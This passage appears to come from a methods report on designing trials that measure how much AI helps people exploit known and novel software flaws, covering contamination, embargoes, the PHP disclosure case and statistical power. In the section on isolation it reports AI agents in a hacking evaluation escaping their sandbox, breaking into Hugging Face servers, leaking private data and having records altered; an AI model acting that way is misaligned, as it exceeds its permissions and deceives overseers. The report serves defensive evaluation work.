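| PACEbench, single flaws | Exploit a known flaw on one computer | 7 of 17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Unclear, because the tested models are obsolete |

The CyberGym score comes from *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. Epoch AI considers the suite "essentially saturated", meaning scores are about as high as they can usefully go. Some of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when a crash from any flaw counts as success.

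GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). If only about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, that is roughly three-quarters of the solvable tasks, and Astra's 42.4% is about two-thirds.

AISI warned in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that environments without defences would soon stop distinguishing the strongest models. AISI's response included Zero Energy, the company network with strong defences. GPT-5.6 Sol failed there every time, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, as Help Net Security reports. No security staff responded to the attack, and the configuration error helped the models, so the real improvement may have been smaller. Even so, organisers who had tested only Sol would have placed the task in a tier for tasks that AI can't do.

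Difficulty changes more slowly for people without AI, but it is less stable for known vulnerabilities than for novel ones. A hard task based on a known vulnerability can become easy on the day somebody publishes an exploit, while an unpublished flaw keeps its tier as long as it stays secret. Organisers should search for new exploits throughout the trial and record when each participant attempted each task, so that they can analyse results from before and after a publication separately.

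Organisers should also keep the same AI model throughout the main trial and reserve some harder tasks that they have already piloted on people without AI. If a stronger model appears, they can give those tasks to a new AI group and a new control group. Comparing the new AI group with the old control group would be cheaper, but the two groups might differ, and any help the new group got from exploits published in the meantime could be mistaken for AI uplift.

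## Using vulnerabilities that have not been published

If a trial uses an unpublished vulnerability, the answer stays off the web and out of a model's training data only while everyone involved keeps it secret. If the flaw is in software that people use, those people remain exposed to attack during that time.

### How answers leak

Leaks through training data distort an uplift trial most directly, because they help only the group using AI. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites an analysis of software engineering tests in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked tasks than on others.

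Keeping the task private solves only part of this problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a model may know the material a task came from even if it never saw the task. In security, that material could be an old bug report about the same code. A new flaw may also follow a pattern that is very common in the training data.

Whether familiarity with a pattern counts as contamination depends on what the trial is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues treat prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a system score without using the ability being tested. A model that recognises a common type of flaw because it has seen thousands of examples has a real ability that would benefit an attacker. But if the task is a textbook exercise with the names changed, solving it is only weak evidence of ability against real targets.

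Answers can also leak during the trial. Software projects keep a history of every change, so a copy of an old version may include a record of the later fix. Both groups have the same files, but an AI agent may search the history routinely, while a novice may not know it exists. File names can also reveal the answer. Korda and Evron note that file names in the Juliet Test Suite, a set of over 80,000 programming examples with deliberate flaws, include the type of flaw.

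Both groups can search the web if both are online, although an agent can read far more pages in an afternoon than a person can. Conversation between participants can also help both groups, since someone who finishes on Monday may talk to a friend in either group who starts on Tuesday.

The effect on uplift can be worked out if the leak gives a complete answer. Suppose it reaches a share *q* of the people who would otherwise have failed, and *q* is the same in both groups. Then:

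measured uplift = (1 − *q*) × true uplift

When an answer leaks, uplift shrinks because more people in the control group than in the AI group would otherwise have failed, so the answer helps more of them. The table uses invented figures in which 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it if nothing leaks.

| Leak | Without AI | With AI | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
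| The answer reaches half of those who would have failed, in the AI group only | 10% | 65% | 55 points |
| The answer reaches half of those who would have failed, in both groups | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| A hint rescues 10% of those who would have failed without AI, and 50% with it | 19% | 65% | 46 points |

The last row is the hardest to guard against, because both groups receive the same information and the trial looks fair.

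### When a hint is enough

In August 2026, a maintainer of software for the OCaml programming language found that an AI agent could do a lot with a hint about a bug. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a library that handles web traffic. This type of flaw lets a request reach files outside the folder that a website is set up to share.

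Madhavapeddy had received a private report of the flaw. Before studying the fix in detail, he asked his own agent to investigate how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, refused because of its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company, found several related problems. His agent also built an exploit for a local server in under a minute. When he posted the fix publicly for comment, his website began receiving requests that used the same technique within about ten minutes.

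His title slightly overstates what he showed. He knew which code was affected and what type of error to look for, which is more than most people would learn from a rumour. Automated scanners also try path traversal, an old and common type of flaw, on many websites, so the timing of the requests suggests but doesn't prove that somebody was watching the code. Still, his experience is good evidence that an agent needs much less than a full advisory.

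Trial organisers should keep the program's name and the type of flaw secret, as well as the flaw itself. If a recruitment notice mentions "a file-handling flaw in a web library", that hint could be enough for the AI group to get most of the answer, while the control group would still have weeks of reading to do.

### Four kinds of held-out flaw

The easiest way for organisers to avoid leaks through training data is to use flaws that became public after the model's training ended, as Xiao and colleagues did with Windows. The flaws are real, and using them puts nobody at extra risk. But participants have to work offline, and a newer model may have learned the answers before the trial starts. Organisers should go by the date of the fix, because the fix is usually public before the CVE entry.

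A real flaw that has been reported privately but not patched is the most realistic substitute for a zero-day. Finding one takes expert work, but there is now a large supply. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which showed in mid-2026 that the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects and that developers had patched 97 of them. If the maintainers agreed, organisers could get a flaw from a company with a backlog like this instead of searching for one.

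Designers can also plant a new error in existing software, or recreate a published error in a different program. Nobody outside the trial uses the altered copy, so no users are exposed. However, a participant could quickly find the error by comparing the copy with the official version. If the program is popular, the model may have been trained on the official code and could detect a missing safety check, which would help only the AI group. Obscure programs are therefore safer. If the error is recreated from a published one, the model may also have been trained on the original advisory.

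Vulnerabilities are easiest to keep secret in private software written for the trial. Basque and colleagues wrote both programs in their study of reverse engineering, so there was no earlier version to compare. Contest organisers also write new challenges regularly, and CTFusion, a benchmark described in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026), tests agents in live competitions before solutions are available. A small program takes little work to write but lacks all the irrelevant code that slows searches of real software. Artificial flaws can also be easier to spot. Korda and Evron cite research in which AI detectors were on average 10.5% more accurate on synthetic examples such as Juliet than on real software.

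| Type of flaw | Realism | Cost | Secrecy | Risk to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed after the training cutoff | High | Low | Protects only against leaks through training data | No added risk |
| Privately reported and unpatched | Highest | High, unless borrowed | Good until somebody leaks or rediscovers it | Users stay exposed |
| Planted in or transferred to other code | Fairly high | Moderate | Good if nobody can compare the original | None, unless the altered copy escapes |
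| Purpose-built private software | Lower for small programs | Low for small programs, very high for large ones | Best | None |

For most trials, a planted flaw in a real but little-known program is probably the best choice. It keeps much of the challenge of reading real code, and organisers can make several versions of similar difficulty. They could also include a few privately reported flaws to test whether the results hold for ones that nobody planted.

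### Five nonpublic environments

Heldt and colleagues have published the most relevant test of AI on unpublished flaws. AI agents, working without human participants, tried to attack and repair software in five nonpublic environments. Four contained real flaws the researchers had investigated, including some still-unpatched ones they had reported privately. The fifth was a protocol variant the researchers had constructed, so it is closer to a planted flaw.

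Seven agent systems, each combining a model with software that lets it use tools, had three hours per task. In half of the conditions, they received a hint about where the flaw was in the source code. Grading programs written by the researchers scored each attack or repair from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and a repair had to keep the software working. The average scores are below.

| Environment | Attack score | Repair score |
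|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Scores differed even more between systems than between environments. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600 on attacks, GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, 0.593, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.133, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.044. In a separate experiment, 17 attacks by GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.118. Hints about the flaw's location did not clearly help that model to attack. Of seven matched pairs of runs, one improved with the hint, two got worse and four stayed the same, but seven pairs are far too few to show that such hints are useless.

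Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 publicly disclosed memory errors. GPT-5.5 successfully attacked 201 of them (96%), Claude Opus 4.7 167 (80%) and GPT-5.3-Codex 161 (77%). The average attack score on the nonpublic environments was only about 0.36.

The comparison doesn't show whether AI does well on public flaws because it has already learned the answers, since almost everything else differed too. None of the three systems that attempted the public flaws was among the seven that attempted the nonpublic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored poorly on the nonpublic flaws but was not tested on the 209 public ones.

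The scoring also differed, because an attack on a public flaw either passed or failed, while an attack on a nonpublic flaw could earn partial credit. An average of 0.333 on a nonpublic flaw could mean that a third of the attempts were perfect, or that every attempt earned a third of the credit. Neither result can be compared directly with an 80% success rate.

The public and nonpublic tasks may also differ in difficulty. All the public flaws were memory errors, and the agents received diagnostic information from a crash. An attack passed if it reproduced the visible signs of the original exploit, which may be much easier than building a new attack from a general instruction. The researchers chose the nonpublic software from their own areas of expertise, so it isn't a random sample. They acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of disclosure from the effects of difficulty,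 choice of system and scoring. They add that a flaw could be in the training data even if it has no public solution.

To estimate contamination, researchers would have to run the same systems, with the same scoring, on published and unpublished flaws that are equally hard for people without AI.

The usual check rejects any exploit that still works on a patched copy of the software. For an unpublished flaw, the organisers have to write the patch themselves, and if it blocks only one route to the flaw, a participant who takes another route will wrongly fail. Heldt and colleagues tested software in which an agent had stopped the original exploit, and found that another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 tests. Some of these tests were on unfinished repairs, so a careful expert should do better than the agent.

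### Rediscovery and the PHP flaws

Organisers who hold back a real flaw risk an attacker finding it in the meantime. In 2017, RAND studied how often such rediscovery happens, but this was before AI could search large amounts of code, so its estimates are now mainly of historical interest. d'Antoine (2026) argues in *Introducing the Half-Day* that an unknown flaw in heavily scanned software should no longer count as a true zero-day, because its remaining life is probably short. Her firm works in this market, and she does not measure the rate of rediscovery, but the events of October 2026 fit her argument well.

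The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites whose server language is known. In August, researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in it that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes a consultant who says that the researchers had help from AI, but that a human decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that the security company Wiz then found both flaws independently. At least two teams had therefore found the same flaws before a patch came out in October. This is one famous case in a very popular program, so the rate of independent rediscovery could be much lower for obscure software.

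PHP's maintainers had known of the issue underlying the flaws for two years but had not seen it as urgent, according to the PHP Foundation's own review, covered in Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that a Wiz researcher told WIRED an attacker could not have used it, "at least, not a human one". A flaw that seems harmless enough to leave unpublished can become dangerous when a better model arrives. This may first become clear during the trial, if someone in the AI group exploits a flaw that the maintainers had considered impractical to exploit.

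The embargo, an agreement to keep the details secret until a set date, failed in several ways during the last few days:

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers start to spread on forums and social media |
| 20 October, 19:30 | The PHP project announces that it will release the fix a day early |
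| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif posts a video of a working attack by mistake, and copies spread |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes the fixed software over six hours early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The official fix is due for release |

The first entry comes from TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, and the rest come from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which summarizes the PHP Foundation's account. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. It could have been a leak or another independent discovery.

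The person behind one of the early posts seems to have acted in good faith. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he says his contact told him there was no embargo, and that her own contact had told her the same. The warning had evidently been lost as the information was passed on. His post contained no technical details of the attack, but gave the range of affected versions and the type of damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* notes that even this can help an attacker.

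Attackers made millions of attempts after the disclosure, but about three weeks later ITPro found only a few confirmed break-ins. This may be partly because PHP servers rearrange their memory at random, which makes the exploit unreliable. The count has probably risen since. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* describes attacks that targeted security gateways and firewalls and sometimes installed backdoors.

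### What organisers owe to users

The ethical question is whether the trial delays the fix. If the maintainers need six weeks to write and test a patch, a trial during those weeks adds a risk of leaks but doesn't otherwise change how long users are exposed. If organisers ask for two extra months to finish the trial, they are exposing users for longer to get their data, and one more uplift estimate is unlikely to justify that for widely used software.

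Publishing immediately can also do harm. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cites an estimate by the internet-scanning company Censys that the PHP flaws exposed over 50 million servers, more than half of which were still unpatched a month after the fix. Attackers learn about all of these servers when the flaws are disclosed. That is a reason to delay publication while maintainers prepare, but not to delay it further for researchers once a fix is ready.

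Maintainers also have little time. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, whose project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then over 40 in a single month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. Organisers who send a clear report, a demonstration and a proposed patch may get the flaw fixed sooner, which would partly offset the risk of using it in a trial.

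The risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know about the flaw. As a hypothetical example, if each person had an independent 0.5% chance of revealing it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 20 people and 39% with 100. A privately reported flaw therefore suits a small experiment better than a large trial.

Using a commercial model also exposes unpublished vulnerabilities to the model's provider, because everything participants paste into the model passes through the provider's servers. Heldt and colleagues used hosted models in their study, so providers processed material about flaws that had no patch. A provider might store this material, show it to staff who investigate misuse, or train later models on it. Organisers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines, but if it is weaker than the best commercial models, the trial will underestimate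 what an attacker could gain.

### A workable protocol

The following rules are for real flaws. Planted flaws and private software need only the parts about isolation, retention and replacement.

**Disclosure deadlines.** Organisers should report the flaw to its maintainers before any participant sees it, and agree a publication date in writing. The agreement has to be explicit because GitHub's private reporting system has no field for such a date (PHP Foundation, *A guide for PHP project maintainers*, 2026). If the maintainers expect to release a fix in six weeks, the trial could run in weeks two and three, leaving a three-week margin. If the fix is ready early, the maintainers should release it and the organisers should retire the task. The usual 90-day disclosure limit is too long to rely on when AI can find the same flaw in that time.

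The agreement should also let the maintainers publish the flaw immediately if its details leak, somebody else reports it or attacks begin. If a participant exploits the flaw more easily than expected, organisers should tell the maintainers the same day. Organisers should not use a flaw that gives strangers control of widely used servers, even if it would make a good task.

Participants should work on machines whose only outside connection is a monitored link to the AI model. Organisers should remove the version history, give files neutral names and search the machine for traces of the fix. Losing the web probably hurts the control group more, because the AI group can still draw on what the model learned in training, so both groups need the same offline reference library. A report of the trial should state that the measured uplift applies to people working offline.

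The test environment must be isolated to prevent details of unpublished vulnerabilities from leaking out, as well as to keep answers from getting in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Heldt and colleagues note that the agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Angulo and colleagues report that some of the agents' own records had been altered. Organisers should therefore monitor the network connection from a separate machine instead of relying on the agent's transcript.

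The contract with the AI provider should forbid training on the trial's data, limit which staff can see it and set a date for deletion. Organisers have to keep their own transcripts, because these may be the only evidence that an agent looked up an answer. They can encrypt the transcripts and restrict access until the flaw is public. Participants should leave without files or notes.

Every document that describes the flaw should state who may see it and when the restriction ends. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use for this. The protocol isn't legally binding, so participants should also sign a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to claim a bounty for the flaw or discuss it with other participants. At the end, organisers should ask each participant whether they had heard anything about the task beforehand.

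Some flaws will become public before the trial ends, so organisers need spare tasks that they have already tested on people without AI. If a trial used ten unpublished flaws and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance of all ten staying unpublished would be only 35%. Two spares would be enough about 93% of the time. These figures assume that the flaws become public independently, which is doubtful if several are in the same program. For example, PHP released patches for 18 more vulnerabilities four weeks after the October fix.

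When a flaw becomes public, organisers should stop using it in both groups. They should also set apart any earlier attempts made since the first sign that outsiders knew about it, even if the official announcement came later. For the PHP flaws, that would mean treating every attempt from 17 October onwards, four days before the fix was released, as suspect.

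## Testing whether uplift differs between the two tasks

To find out whether AI helps more with known vulnerabilities than with novel ones, researchers have to estimate the difference between two uplifts:

gap = (uplift on known-flaw tasks) − (uplift on novel-flaw tasks)

Suppose AI raises success from 40% to 70% on known flaws and from 40% to 60% on novel ones. The uplifts are 30 and 20 percentage points, so the gap (known minus novel) is 10 points. A negative gap would mean that AI helps more with novel flaws. Statisticians call a nonzero gap an interaction, because the effect of one factor (access to AI) depends on another (the type of task).

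### Why two separate tests are not enough

Researchers often test each uplift separately. But even if the uplift is statistically significant on known flaws and not on novel ones, this doesn't show that AI helps more with known flaws. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), using two experiments that find effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. (The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance.) Only the effect of 25 is significant, but the difference between the effects is 15 with a standard error of 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance. If these were uplifts in percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −13 to 43 points.

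This mistake is common even in good journals. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. Of these, 157 compared two effects in a way that invited the error, and 79 of those contained it. In about a third of the 79, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that a proper test would have supported the claim anyway, but they couldn't tell for the rest.

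Researchers should therefore calculate the gap itself and report it with a confidence interval.

### A model of success

A trial with many people and many vulnerabilities needs a model that separates their effects. The usual model works with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and 50% to odds of 1. The model adds up influences on the logarithm of the odds, because this can take any value, while a percentage has to stay between 0 and 100:

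log-odds of success = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × known + *d* × (AI × known) + person + flaw + (AI × flaw)

Here "AI" is 1 for a participant with AI and 0 for one without it, and "known" is 1 for a known flaw and 0 for a novel one. The terms have these meanings:

- *a* is how well an average participant without AI does on an average novel flaw.
- *b* is the effect of AI on novel flaws.
- *c* is how much easier the known flaws are than the novel ones for people without AI.
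- *d* is the interaction: how much larger the effect of AI is on known flaws than on novel ones.
- "Person" is how much better or worse this participant is than average.
- "Flaw" is how much easier or harder this vulnerability is than others of its type.
- "AI × flaw" is how much more or less AI helps with this vulnerability than with others of its type.

The last three terms treat the people and the vulnerabilities as samples from larger populations. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of human reasoning, explains why tasks should be treated this way. Researchers who test people on a few logic puzzles usually want to learn about such puzzles in general. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, included terms for both the participant and the question when comparing the written responses of novices with and without AI.

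If AI is especially good at one of the three known flaws in a trial, leaving out the AI × flaw term may make this look like evidence about known flaws in general. When everybody attempts both types of task, the model should also include a separate ability for each person on each type, since someone who is good at building exploits may be poor at finding flaws.

### How the choice of scale can reverse the answer

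Researchers can compare the uplifts in percentage points or in odds, and the two scales can lead to opposite conclusions. The rates in this table are invented.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Uplift in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw | 60% | 80% | 20 | 2.7 |
| Novel flaw | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5.2 |

The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. With AI, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4 for the known flaw and from about 0.010 to 0.053 for the novel one. The gain in percentage points is five times as large for the known flaw, but the odds ratio is about twice as large for the novel one.

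The interaction term *d* would be about −0.67, even though the gap is +16 points. A researcher who looked only at the sign of *d* would report that AI helps more with novel flaws, and might not realise that the percentages show the opposite. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, warns about this trap, which he traces to one of the most cited economics papers of the century. Researchers can avoid it by using the fitted model to predict each participant's chance of success with and without AI, then calculating the gap from those predictions.

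Both answers in the table are correct, but they answer different questions. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. Researchers who report an interaction therefore convey very little unless they also name the scale.

VanderWeele and Knol recommend examining both scales, but argue that differences matter more for public health because they show how many people an intervention would help. In one of their examples, which uses data on lung cancer, exposure to asbestos adds about 3.6 percentage points to a smoker's risk and 0.6 points to a non-smoker's, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. Ratios would rank the two groups the other way, because exposure multiplies a smoker's risk by about 4.7 and a non-smoker's by about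 6.

For the same reason, percentage points are the better main measure for an uplift trial. If 1,000 people attempted each task in the table, AI would add 200 successes on the known flaw and 40 on the novel one. The resulting harm also depends on how often attackers attempt each task and what they gain from it.

Odds ratios may be more useful for predicting what happens when the starting rates change. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, use simulated data on a mentoring programme that reduces resignations. The share who quit falls from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among office workers. The programme prevents more resignations in the office, but it reduces the odds of quitting by a larger factor among remote workers. If the high resignation rate in the office is temporary, the company may do better in the long run by mentoring remote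 workers.

Similarly, suppose success without AI rose to 20% on the novel flaw, because public tools improved, and fell to 20% on the known flaw, because it became harder. If the odds ratios in the table stayed the same, AI would raise success to about 57% on the novel flaw and 40% on the known one. The gap would then be −17 points instead of +16. But nobody knows whether the odds ratios would stay the same, so this is only a forecast, whereas the +16-point gap describes what happened in the trial.

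The scale matters much less if the control group does equally well on both tasks. The task with the higher success rate with AI then has the larger uplift, whether measured in percentage points, as a ratio or in odds. This is another reason to match known and novel tasks by the control group's success rate. The scales also agree on which task has the larger uplift if AI raises success on one task and lowers it on the other, perhaps by sending people after false leads.

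When successes are rare, the two scales can also give very different impressions of how precise a trial is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. It estimated the effect of AI as −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which seems to rule out a large benefit. As an odds ratio, the same result is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the odds of success by three-quarters or more than doubled them. Researchers should report both measures and the number of successes in each group.

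### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, as Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The standard error depends on the variance of the results, which for a task that people either pass or fail is greatest when half of them pass. It is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. With this worst-case variance, the number of people needed to detect one uplift is:

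people per group = 2 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ uplift²

For an uplift of 18 points, this gives 3.92 ÷ 0.18², or about 121 people in each group. The equivalent formula for the gap adds the variance from four groups instead of two:

people per cell = 4 × 2.8² × 0.25 ÷ gap²

A cell is one combination of task and AI access, such as novel flaws without AI. For a gap of 13 points, each cell needs about 464 people. The 18- and 13-point figures are estimates from the RAND trial, though its 13-point gap was between novices and technical participants, not between types of task.

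| What the trial has to detect | Design | People per group or cell | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An 18-point uplift on one task | Two groups | 121 | 242 |
| A 13-point gap between uplifts | Four cells, with one task per person | 464 | 1,856 |
| A 13-point gap between uplifts | Two groups, with both tasks per person and a correlation of 0.5 | 232 | 464 |

Detecting the gap between the two uplifts takes nearly eight times as many people as detecting the larger uplift alone, because the gap is smaller and combines chance variation from four cells instead of two. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a similar rule: if the second effect is 70% smaller than the first, detecting the difference takes four times as many people in each cell and, with twice as many cells, eight times as many in total. Here, the uplift of 5 points is 72% smaller than the uplift of 18.

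A trial with too few people can also exaggerate the gap in uplift between the two tasks. With 121 people in each cell, enough to detect an 18-point uplift on either task, a trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a true 13-point gap. The estimated gap would have to be at least 18 points to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction would overstate the true gap by more than a third. In Gelman's example, where the chance of detection is 10%, significant estimates average over three times the true effect.

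Testing everyone on both tasks requires fewer participants because researchers can compare each person's two results. Part of the variation comes from differences in skill, which cancel out if skill affects both results. The number needed per group is 464 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two results within a group. A correlation of 0.5 gives 232 people, and 0.2 gives 371.

A correlation of 0.5 is only possible if the tasks are fairly similar in difficulty. If 60% of the control group solve the known flaw and 1% solve the novel one, the correlation can't exceed about 0.08, because nearly everyone who solves the known flaw must fail on the novel one. Organisers should estimate the correlation in a pilot instead of assuming a convenient value. They also need to report the standard error of the gap in uplift, since readers can't work it out from separate error bars for each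 task, which, as Nieuwenhuis and colleagues explain, don't reflect the correlation.

The worst-case variance is too high for the invented rates in the previous section, where success on novel flaws is rare. At those rates, about 140 people per cell would be enough to detect the 16-point gap. Detecting the opposite interaction in odds, where AI helps more with novel flaws, would take about 2,300 per cell, because only 1% of people succeed on novel flaws without AI, or one or two of every 140 on average. A trial of ordinary size could therefore find clear evidence that AI helps more with known flaws in percentage points, but no clear evidence about odds.

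Showing that AI helps equally with both tasks is harder still. To show that the two uplifts are within 5 points of each other, a trial with one task per person would need roughly 3,400 people per cell, even if the true gap were zero. No hacking trial is likely to be that large, so researchers who find no significant gap will usually have to say they don't know which task AI helps with more.

### Order and learning

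If everyone attempts both tasks, the first can affect performance on the second. People may learn to use a debugger while exploiting a known flaw, which helps them look for a novel one, or they may be tired by the second day.

Such effects don't bias the estimated gap if they are the same with and without AI, because they cancel out when each uplift is calculated. But people may learn less from a task when AI does most of the work. Suppose practice adds 10 points to the control group's success rate on the second task and 4 points to the AI group's. If everyone does the novel task second, the trial will understate uplift on novel flaws by 6 points and shift the estimated gap by 6 points towards known flaws.

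Organisers can solve this by randomly giving half of each group the known task first and the other half the novel task first. Both uplifts are then 3 points too low, and the gap is correct. This works only if practice on each task helps equally with the other. If experience of known flaws helps people find novel ones but not the reverse, some bias will remain. Comparing only first attempts removes that bias, but a trial with 232 people per group would then have just 116 per group for each task. A practice session for everyone before the trial, including practice with the AI for those who will have it, should reduce the problem.

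The order of individual vulnerabilities matters too. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that showing every participant the same sequence mixes up the effect of each item with the effect of its position. A vulnerability that always comes last may look hard only because participants are tired when they reach it.

Some studies also switch AI access on and off for the same person. In one part of Zhang and colleagues' study, ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. This removes differences in skill between the groups, but someone who learns a technique from AI can use it on the next task without AI. The control results then improve, and the measured uplift shrinks. For hacking tasks, where one explanation may be useful for days, it is probably safer to keep each person in the same group throughout.

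### Why the number of vulnerabilities matters

The sample sizes given so far only support conclusions about the particular vulnerabilities in the trial. A trial with one known flaw and one novel flaw can show that AI helps more with the first than the second, but even with thousands of participants it can't show that AI helps more with known flaws in general. The difference could come from the programming language, the type of error or some quirk of either program.

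*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* explains that ordinary sample-size calculations ignore this problem because they treat the tasks as fixed. It also finds that when a set of people attempts a set of tasks, the chance of detecting an effect usually approaches a maximum below 100% as more people are added. This maximum depends on the tasks and may be low.

For the gap in uplift, the important quantity is how much AI's benefit varies from one flaw to another of the same type. Differences in difficulty alone mostly cancel out, because both groups attempt the same flaws. Let *s* be the standard deviation of true uplift across flaws and *m* the number of flaws of each type. With unlimited participants, the standard error of the gap is still:

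*s* × √(2 ÷ *m*)

The table assumes that *s* is 15 points and the true gap is 13 points. With that *s* and an average uplift of 20 points, AI would give 5 to 35 points of uplift on about two-thirds of flaws.

| Flaws of each type | Standard error of the gap, with unlimited participants | Highest possible chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 points | 9% |
| 3 | 12 points | 19% |
| 10 | 7 points | 49% |
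| 21 | 5 points | 80% |
| 40 | 3 points | 97% |

The chances for one or three flaws are optimistic because they depend on researchers already knowing *s*, which is hard to estimate well from so few flaws.

A real trial also has a limited number of people. With 232 people per group and 21 flaws of each type, both sources of variation contribute equally, and the chance of detecting the gap falls to about 50%. To get back to 80%, organisers could double both numbers, to 464 people per group and 42 flaws of each type. Each person could attempt just one flaw of each type, chosen at random, so that about 11 people in each group attempt each flaw. Spreading people across flaws is usually much better than having everyone attempt the same two, though organisers must prepare and check more tasks.

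These numbers depend heavily on *s*, which organisers would have to estimate from a pilot. Figures from other fields are a poor guide. In a worked example in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, differences between participants account for 29% of the variation in results and differences between items for only 6%. Vulnerabilities probably differ from each other far more than those items do. Ten flaws in the same program also provide less information than ten in different programs, because AI may be unusually good or bad with that program's code.

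Comparing public with unpublished flaws always involves different flaws, because a flaw can't be both at once. Testing whether giving participants a description of a flaw makes AI more useful should take far fewer flaws, because the trial can use the same ones with and without the description, so their peculiarities largely cancel out.

### Time limits and unfinished searches

Some people find a novel flaw in an hour, while others search for weeks without success. A trial needs a time limit, and the choice of limit can determine whether AI appears to help more with known or novel vulnerabilities.

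In the example below, AI makes people twice as fast at both tasks, cutting the average time from 4 hours to 2 for a known flaw and from 40 hours to 20 for a novel one. The example also assumes that a person's chance of succeeding in the next hour doesn't depend on how long they have already worked.

| Time limit | Known flaw, without AI → with AI | Uplift | Novel flaw, without AI → with AI | Uplift |
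|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 63% → 86% | 23 points | 10% → 18% | 9 points |
| 8 hours | 86% → 98% | 12 points | 18% → 33% | 15 points |
| 40 hours | 100% → 100% | 0 points | 63% → 86% | 23 points |

AI seems to help much more with known flaws than novel ones when the time limit is 4 hours, but to help only with novel ones when it is 40 hours. At 8 hours, the limit RAND set for its harder challenges, the two uplifts are nearly the same. Organisers should therefore choose the limit before the trial and explain which attackers it is meant to represent, because the right limit for a criminal who tries a target for an afternoon differs from that for a team that can spend a month on it.

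Each task should have its own time limit. If participants can divide 16 hours between the two tasks as they like, those with AI may finish the known flaw quickly and spend the rest of the time searching for the novel one. That would increase measured uplift on novel flaws even if AI didn't help with the search. Real attackers do benefit from this saved time, but a trial that allows it wouldn't show separately how much AI helps with each task.

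Researchers need to report success and speed separately. The simplest main measure is the share of each group that succeeds within the time limit. For speed, researchers can plot the share that has succeeded by the end of each hour, counting everyone who started. Someone who finds nothing in 8 hours is counted as taking longer than 8 hours. Recording their time as 8 hours would make slow searches look faster than they are, and dropping them would make the group look more successful than it was. A median time can't be reported if fewer than half of a group succeed. In the example, this happens in both groups for the novel flaw, so the trial shows only that both medians are longer than 8 hours.

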